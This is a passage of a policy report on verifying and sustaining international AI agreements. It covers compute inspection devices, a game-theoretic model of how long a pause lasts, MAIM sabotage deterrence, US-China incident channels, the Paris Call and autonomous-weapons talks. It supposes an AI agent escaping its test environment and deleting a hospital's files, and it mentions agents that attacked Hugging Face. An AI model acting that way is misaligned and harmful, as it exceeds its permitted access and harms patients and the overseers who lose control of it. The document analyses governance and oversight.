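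The MIRI draft also covers smaller violations than the six layers are meant to detect. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips could do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, four times the MIRI limit. Their fairly hopeful conclusion therefore applies to an agreement about the very largest projects, and gives much less support to one that starts at 16 chips. A higher limit would be easier to check and would leave hobbyists and universities alone, but it would also allow more capable models.

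### Checking a model without seeing it

Inspections that prove compliance can also reveal secrets, which has prevented many arms control agreements. The problem is especially bad for AI because an inspector with access to a company's computers might be able to copy its best model onto a pocket-sized device, whereas a nuclear inspector can't carry out a warhead. By allowing such inspections, the United States would give a rival the chance to steal the models the agreement was supposed to control.

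Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would let inspectors check a data centre's work without reading its data. It relies on a *hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The system would work as follows:

1. Every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world passes through the device.
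2. The device calculates a hash of all the data going in or out and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
3. The owner stores the original data.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
5. The facility confirms that the data fits the hashes, runs the work again and tells the inspectors whether it obeyed the rules.

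The inspectors never see the model or the customers' messages, and the owner can't substitute different data later because it would not match the original hashes. The design builds on several earlier proposals, including the "digital perimeters" that Harack and colleagues suggested in 2025. Those would also record a commitment to everything that crosses a cluster's boundary.

Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the device, so the design splits the light in the optical cable that carries the hashes, letting the owner see everything the inspectors receive. A cheating owner might try to smuggle out results in the timing of messages or in unused parts of the message labels. To prevent this, the device would resend messages at its own pace and replace those parts with random numbers, which the two sides would generate together so that neither could control them. The two governments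 would therefore not need a single processor that they both trust.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but they had not built one when they published the design in June 2026. The design can't prevent secret training inside the data centre, only make it hard to get the results out through the cables. Guards would still have to stop anyone from physically carrying them out.

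*Confidential computing* is another way to keep secrets. Some chips can lock a program and its data inside a protected area that even the chip's owner can't read. The inspectors put in their test, the company puts in its model, and only the result comes out. If the result is just "pass" or "fail", the inspectors learn hardly anything else. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But all the participants wanted the pilot to succeed. A hostile government would have a strong motive to break into the protected area, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could do so with current versions.

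Some proposed hardware could also enforce the rules. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, inspect its memory and control which other chips it could exchange data with. If anyone opened the enclosure, it could destroy the chip. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The MIRI draft mentions a way for the Executive Council to turn chips off remotely. A government might reasonably fear that its rival would find a way to use that switch in a crisis, when hospitals and armies might depend on the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

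### Ready methods and discreet methods

The methods that governments could use today are mostly the ones that reveal the most to inspectors, who can already visit data centres, read the code and watch the engineers. Scher and Thiergart find that most of the more discreet methods need years of research, and they stress that giving inspectors more access can often substitute for these methods. An early agreement is therefore technically possible, but only between governments willing to give foreign officials access to their most valuable machines.

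Waiting for better methods also makes checking harder, because each year there are more chips to find and better algorithms make each chip more useful to a cheat. Baker and colleagues doubt that inspectors could keep a given level of AI ability out of reach forever. They see checking mainly as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before similar models spread.

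Governments can start testing ways to check compliance before they reach an agreement. The United States and China could each test power sensors and network taps in their own data centres, and pay experts to try to fool them. Baker and colleagues recommend such pilot projects and contests, and list unsolved problems, such as how to build a small computing centre that two rivals can both guard. If neither country solves these problems before a crisis, the two governments will have to choose between very intrusive inspections and trusting each other's word.

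## Whether an agreement would hold over time

Inspections can reveal a violation without stopping it. In March 1935 Germany publicly announced that it had an air force and was bringing back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Three months later Britain signed an agreement letting Germany build a navy 35 percent as large as Britain's, which Versailles also forbade. The American strategist Fred Iklé asked in *After Detection—What?* (1961) what good it does to discover a violation if nobody is in a position to respond.

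If a state broke out of an agreement on frontier AI, the injured state would need enough time to act before the breakout became decisive, a response that works, and a good enough reason to use it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how much time a state would have to act and how that time changes during a pause.

### How a follower catches up

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, meaning what it learns from the leader. Its speed is

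a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it every month and ends up relying on its own, slower research. When a is constant, the follower needs this many months to catch up:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

If diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress when the leader stops, a six-month lag implies that δ is about 0.13 and that the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The leader could therefore pause for twice the length of its lead before the follower drew level.

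In the full model, research also speeds up as AI improves, and catching up again takes 12 months. But Gan took that figure as an input from the AI Futures Project's scenario and worked backwards to find that diffusion would have to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

### Why the window shrinks

Suppose a leading country and a follower agree to stop making AI more capable but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

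Companies keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A secret programme that begins a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that begins on the first day. Diffusion doesn't speed up in the same way, so the catch-up time falls by less than half, from 12 months to 8.6.

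The window shrinks even though neither country has a better model. Inspections that reliably found a secret programme within ten months would be good enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

### How much monitoring is worth paying for

A shorter window requires more monitoring, and governments will pay only so much for it. Gan uses invented payoffs to find the limit. Survival is worth 1 to each country, sole control of the technology is worth another 4, and a half share of control is worth 2. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A country can then expect:

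- 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause;
- 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 if it advances and the other never responds;
- 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race;
- 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.

A country that discovers cheating in time will restart its own programme, because racing is worth more to it than waiting. The cheating country then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

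With a 12-month window, the agreement requires monitoring that would find a secret programme in 31 months on average. Halving the window doubles the monitoring required. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, the two countries reach this limit when the window is 6.89 months. If the leader can restart immediately, they reach it 18.9 months into the pause.

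| Months into the pause | Response window | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes, barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

After two years, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than pay for it.

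Even before then, the agreement gives only limited protection. A 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. A government that wanted a 90 percent chance of catching a breakout in time would need six times as much monitoring from the first day. At Gan's price, that would cost 5.2, far more than the 1.5 the government gains from the agreement.

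### What would make the agreement last longer

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
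| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, cutting the risk of catastrophe by about a third in Gan's simulation of a three-year pause. This makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, so a shorter window is enough. With cheaper monitoring, the countries can sustain cooperation until the follower no longer has time to catch up before the pause ends.

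A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much compute, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring the follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for at Gan's original price. At half that price, an agreement could at least begin.

These variations matter for China because the follower in the main example is very weak, with its own research running only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American developers have 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, which would put China at about 6 percent. Under Gan's assumptions, Chinese research would then run at a quarter of the American speed. In the closest case Gan reports, where the follower's research runs at 27 percent of the leader's speed, cooperation lasts only until month 8.

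### What this means for a five-year pause

Plan A's pause would last much longer than cooperation does in any of these examples. Promising a longer pause doesn't help. When Gan extended the planned pause from three years to six, in a version of the scenario with slower AI progress, cooperation still lasted only 19 months, or 28 months with matched safety research.

Plan A requires companies to publish their research, which could also shorten the window by bringing the countries closer to equal. When two countries are equal, any secret progress puts the cheating country ahead, so the window depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months of normal progress, Gan's formula gives a window of 12 months at the start, less than four months after two years, and about 16 days after five years.

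That last figure assumes that compute grows about a thousandfold during the pause, which seems unlikely. Companies would still want chips to serve their customers, but they would have less reason to buy them if they could not train better models. Gan treats the growth of compute as given and doesn't model this effect. A treaty could limit how many chips each country has as well as what their owners do with them, and the window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing.

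Scher and colleagues argue that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement should be enough to address the worry that a country with plenty of chips could break out too quickly for others to stop it. Gan's results suggest that this approach becomes harder every month unless governments limit the supply of chips. Governments could also require faster detection as the pause goes on, or schedule an earlier restart.

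### How far to trust the numbers

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a single-author working paper by Gan, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and then checked the output. It does not estimate how long a real treaty would last. Its simulations take the speed of AI progress, the follower's lag and the catastrophe risks from a scenario, and Gan concedes that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The finding that growing compute shortens the window is more reliable, because it follows from the model's structure rather than from particular payoffs.

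Much also depends on what counts as decisive. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower overtakes it. But if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader did nothing for three years, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because the follower, once in front, has nobody to learn from and progresses slowly. Gan's dates apply only if even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because the follower could use it to attack the leader's networks.

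The threat to restart is less credible if racing is very dangerous, so two governments that paused because they feared a race would find it hard to threaten each other with one. In the underlying scenario, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan uses that figure, the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart its own programme, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to work, but from month 10.4 cooperation is again unsustainable.

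Finally, Gan leaves out false alarms and the secrets inspectors might learn, both of which could make an agreement harder to keep. But countries that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating.

### Other ways to respond

A state that doesn't want to restart the race could respond in other ways.

| Response | Probable speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Months or years | The breakout may succeed first |
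| Resumed development | Weeks or months | It restarts the race |
| Inspectors disable the cheat's chips | Days, if they are already on site | The cheat can throw them out |
| Hardware that lets each side halt the other | Hours or days | It does nothing to hidden chips |
| Force | Hours or days | It could start a war between nuclear powers |

Sanctions have usually worked too slowly for a window of a few months. The UN took more than four years to impose them on Iran after its secret nuclear sites came to light. A country cut off from new chips for cheating would still have the chips it already owned. Finke thinks that under an ordinary treaty the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, since a violation would do them little other harm. Reputation matters most to a country that needs to keep trading with others, and Finke isn't sure that a country with advanced AI would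 need to.

Finke also describes a more favourable arrangement in which each party can shut down the other's AI infrastructure. For example, each chip might stop working unless it received a new code, signed by both governments, every week. If the United States refused to sign, China's registered chips would stop within a week, and China could do the same to American chips.

This would be quick and avoid bloodshed. But a careful cheater would use chips without the lock, and either government could withhold its signature during a quarrel about Taiwan or tariffs. Finke assumes in his own plan that no such system will be available.

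Under the MIRI draft, countries would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a forbidden project. If those failed, countries could disrupt the project by other means. The draft compares this with past interventions, some involving force, to stop violations of arms control agreements.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain a race without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate.

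Like Katzke and Futerman, they argue that a state facing domination by a rival's superintelligence has a strong reason to attack the project first. Another reason is that the rival might lose control of it. The attacker could start by secretly corrupting a training run and, if that failed, destroy the data centre. A government that foresaw this would have less reason to start such a project.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that such projects are easy to attack because frontier data centres are hard to hide, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

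#### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize would have to be to justify a nuclear first strike:

V = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the attempt. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 10 percent, the prize must be worth at least 910 to justify an attack. If π is 90 percent, a prize of about 12 is enough. Hidden missiles and submarines keep π low, so each side can safely wait.

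The paper assumes that the loser of a race to AGI could not retaliate, which makes waiting dangerous. That assumption may be too strong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that a state would have to meet many demanding technical conditions before it could stop worrying about retaliation. But it warns that rivals might start a preventive war merely because they feared for their survival.

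Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He says MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on striking first, but reply that it only has to work for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

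#### Whether states could find and hit the right target

Mazarr doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war. The first objection depends on the aim of the attack. Stopping a country's whole AI industry might mean hitting hundreds of sites, but cutting the power to one data centre could interrupt a large training run. The second objection is harder to answer, because satellites can't detect a breakthrough in software.

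In an earlier RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other so anxiously that it might attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself. They want governments to reduce it by discussing their limits, allowing some inspections and starting with minor sabotage.

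Rivals would fear each other without mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), but this doesn't show that MAIM would make an attack less likely. A government that has prepared an attack and announced what would trigger it may find it harder to back down.

#### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Hendrycks and Khoja also answer Rehman and colleagues' objection that a state loses its project whether it abandons the project or a rival destroys it. If sabotage stops four out of five attempts to build superintelligence, a state that tries still has a 20 percent chance of success, while a state that holds back has none. If the prize is as large as MAIM's supporters believe, the losses from a failed project may not deter states from trying.

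They reply that the threat would still be useful. A determined state would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose safer methods to avoid an attack. If it ignored smaller acts of sabotage, its rivals would at least know what it intended. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would slow a rival down, but that is a weaker claim than saying no state would dare to try.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect deterrence to delay progress but not stop it permanently. They add that if developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

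#### Where to draw the line

MAIM's supporters would treat fully autonomous AI research as a *red line*, a step that would provoke sabotage. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years according to most forecasts, and that states could choose an earlier red line if necessary. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive.

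But an attack that blacks out a country is obvious to everyone, whereas a company can hand over its research to AI a little at a time. If Amodei is right that AI has already begun to improve itself, rivals may disagree about whether a company has crossed the line.

There may also be no single moment when an attack is clearly worthwhile. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and his colleague Oscar Delaney doubt that either power could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, believe that autonomous research could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Neither country has much reason to risk a war over gradual progress. Sudden progress would give them a much stronger reason, but perhaps little time to act on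 it.

#### Whether to protect the data centres

MAIM works only if each country's AI projects remain open to attack. Mazarr instead proposes that both powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects while they disperse and protect their own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that Washington threaten sanctions and other penalties against states that steal or sabotage American AI. It calls the lack of such a strategy a significant gap.

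Better security would also help a treaty last. In Gan's model, halving diffusion gives the leader almost three more months before the follower catches up. The same security would make sabotage harder. MAIM would leave weaknesses open for saboteurs, and thieves can use many of them too.

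## Agreements short of a treaty

A *confidence-building measure* lowers the risk that rival states misunderstand each other. Typical examples are a hotline, advance notice of missile tests and an invitation to watch military exercises. Unlike a treaty that caps training runs or a threat to sabotage a data centre, such a measure leaves each side free to build what it likes. Governments find these measures easier to accept than limits because nobody has to give up a weapon or let inspectors into a secret site.

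### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long message from Khrushchev took almost 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in translation. A second, harsher one arrived before the Americans had answered. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to link Moscow and Washington directly by teleprinter. They chose writing over speech because hurried interpreters make mistakes, so the famous red telephone never existed. Operators sent test messages every hour.

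The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

The hotline did nothing to slow the arms race. The Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and about 40,000 in 1986.

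A hotline also requires both governments to be willing to talk. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

### The US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, but they did not publish a joint text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' separate statements, which differ slightly. Their officials have since disagreed more seriously about the purpose of the dialogue.

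| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **The term "super intelligence"** | Both leaders agreed to use it | Beijing "respects the US side's wording" |
| **Link to global governance** | The dialogue must not drift towards it | The dialogue is a pathway to AI that benefits everyone, and the UN should have the central role |

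Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports the Chinese comment on the wording, and Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports the one on the UN. The disagreement over the name matters little, but the one over purpose could cause trouble later, for instance if China wanted to share the results with other countries through the UN.

The AI talks between the United States and China are part of their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the first round took place in September under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already met once to discuss AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September round. Including AI in the trade negotiations gives it senior attention, but a tariff dispute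 could interrupt the talks.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the planned dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible topics.

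The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next round for 27 November. It is unclear whether it took place, and no result is known. The Chinese government had said little in advance. When a reporter asked in October about the date and the officials' rank, a foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the question to another department, according to Beijing Daily.

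Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second.

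Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of weapons. Trump said that both leaders favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis". Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech report iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Neither the Chinese account nor Trump's appears in a written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

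The idea has a precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but the White House published at the time what Biden and Xi had agreed.

### When an agent disables a hospital

The value of the incident channel depends on details that neither government has published. Suppose an American company is testing an agent overnight. The agent escapes the test environment, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and deletes the files that the hospital's booking and records systems need, so surgeons cancel operations. Nobody at the company told the agent to do this, and nobody there has noticed.

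The Chinese authorities would learn of the damage quickly, because Chinese rules require operators to report serious network incidents within hours. They would see an intrusion coming from American servers. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an attack was not deliberate.

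The US government could use the channel to explain an AI incident only if it knew about the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The reporting laws in California and New York would help only slightly, because those reports go to state offices, not to the federal officials who would use the channel.

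The channel would work better if the victim could use it to ask questions, because shorter deadlines would not solve the main problem, which is slow discovery. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare intrusion, so even a deadline of 72 hours after discovery would have left Australia waiting 57 days. If China were attacked, it could send the time of the attack and the addresses it came from, and American officials could ask the handful of companies able to build such an agent to check their logs the same day.

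| Point to settle | Options | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who reports at home** | The developer, the data centre or the victim | American state laws cover some developers; no common rule |
| **What counts as an incident** | Any unauthorised access, or only serious harm | No published definition |
| **Who receives the report abroad** | A technical office, a ministry or a leader's staff | Not public |
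| **How soon** | Hours after discovery, or after an investigation | Not public |
| **What the message contains** | A bare warning, or logs and technical details | Not public |

Experts disagree about the threshold. Triolo expects an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country to be one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system before the September summit for incidents that amount to national security threats. A hospital shutdown might not meet that threshold.

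A low threshold would produce many trivial messages, which officials might stop reading carefully, while a high one would delay the first message until after the damage. One compromise is to let technical staff exchange minor reports and involve leaders only in the worst cases. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, proposes alerting both leaders quickly if an agent affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

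Sisson separates accidents from deliberate attacks, but a government that had ordered the attack could also use the channel to call it an accident, a weakness the hotline shared. To be believed, the Americans would probably have to hand over the agent's logs and show that they had shut it down. The logs might reveal how to break into other hospitals, or how the company's best model works. Triolo says that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects such information.

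If the agent ran on a model that anyone can download, there might be no developer to report the incident. An anonymous user could run a Chinese model on a rented server in Virginia and attack a hospital in Ohio. The American and Chinese governments would have to decide whether the attack counts as a Chinese incident.

Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. He suggests that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response, instead of a single fixed red line. In the hospital case, for example, a brief intrusion might call for an exchange between technicians, a lasting shutdown for a call between ministers, and deaths for a call between presidents.

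Graded levels would suit a technology that changes every few months, because officials could move a type of incident up or down without renegotiating everything. Both governments would also avoid having to say exactly which step in AI research would justify an attack, as MAIM's supporters must. But Liu's scheme is better suited to accidents than to a secret project, because a response level only specifies whom officials should call afterwards, without setting out in advance what a state must not do, as a red line does.

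In an opinion piece for Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri said the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. If those steps became duties, the dialogue would go beyond confidence-building.

### The Paris Call

France sought a broader agreement the same month. On 9 November, President Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, and some signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes the full text and a list of signatories.

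The nine governments on that list are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

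The signatories made three commitments:

- They will set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and publish the results that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- Everyone in the industry will answer for their part in it. Developers will disclose their models' known risks and keep the ability to shut models down, even during training and internal use.
- They will share information about serious incidents and build early-warning systems. Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels.

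The promise about training and internal use goes further than the EU's AI Act. It would cover tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and both companies signed.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is weak, and the text supports that criticism. Signatories face no penalty, and they did not agree on a level of risk at which a company must stop. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate". On cross-border incidents, the signatories recognised only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Call also repeats much of what companies had promised in Seoul in 2024. A deadline for warning foreign victims would have made it more useful to Australia, which is not a signatory.

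The Call relies partly on the *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science* for its technical work. Governments launched this group in San Francisco in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and renamed it a year later. Its original members were the EU and nine countries, including the United States but not China. The members compare methods by testing the same models. This work could eventually settle disputes like the one over how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier. The network can't require a company to hand over a model or to act on the results.

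### Autonomous weapons

Governments' longest-running attempt at AI arms control concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Talks began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and has 128 members.

On 21 November 2026 the members agreed to spend two more years on the elements of a possible accord. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, tried and failed to start negotiations on actual rules. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted those negotiations to begin this year. Countries may now propose either binding or optional rules, according to Mother Jones.

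Nearly 100 countries favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection would have been enough to block them. Activists blamed Russia in particular for the obstruction.

The opponents want to stay free to develop weapons they expect to need. American officials have long argued that the existing laws of war cover these weapons and that greater precision could spare civilians. Speed is probably the best argument against a strict ban. A missile at twice the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in about 15 seconds, so warships have since the 1980s carried guns that can fire at missiles automatically. An exception for such defences would be reasonable, but drones make the boundary hard to draw. Mother Jones reports that AI steers many drones in Ukraine for the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an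 hour, that takes 18 seconds, during which the soldier who may have chosen the target can no longer call the drone back if a child walks into view.

China's position is less clear. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and it defined such weapons so narrowly that few real ones would qualify. In November 2026 it issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting multilateral governance of military AI, according to the Egyptian outlet Sada Elbalad.

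Consensus has worked in this forum before. In 1995 the members banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had come to depend on them. While the members have been discussing autonomous weapons, armies have built and used the first versions. Supporters of a ban could leave the forum and write their own treaty, as campaigners against landmines did in 1997. That treaty led to the destruction of tens of millions of mines, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would probably face the same pressure.

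### Whether small steps lead to binding limits

The Cold War offers some encouragement. In 1986, 35 states agreed in Stockholm to announce large military exercises in Europe and to accept short-notice inspections of them. The Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its territory for decades. Fifteen months later it signed the INF Treaty, which required much more intrusive inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev's new policy explains much of both decisions, but the Stockholm agreement let his government try inspections where little was at stake.

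Modest agreements can also outlast treaty limits on weapons. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. These notices are useful, but they do not stop either country from building more missiles.

A small step can replace a limit only if governments would otherwise have agreed on the limit. It seems the US and China would not have. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But in Geneva, nearly 100 governments were ready to negotiate binding rules, and two more years of talks give them a reason to wait.

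Small steps could still weaken support for limits by letting leaders claim they have dealt with the problem. The understanding on military AI carries this risk because Bessent presented it as a major achievement. Nobody has published its terms, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, nobody has explained how anyone would monitor it.

The incident channel could do more for a future treaty. To run it, both governments would have to define an incident, require their companies to report incidents, and train staff who know their counterparts by name. Inspectors checking a compute limit would need much of the same groundwork. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least publish a definition and name the office responsible for the channel in each country.
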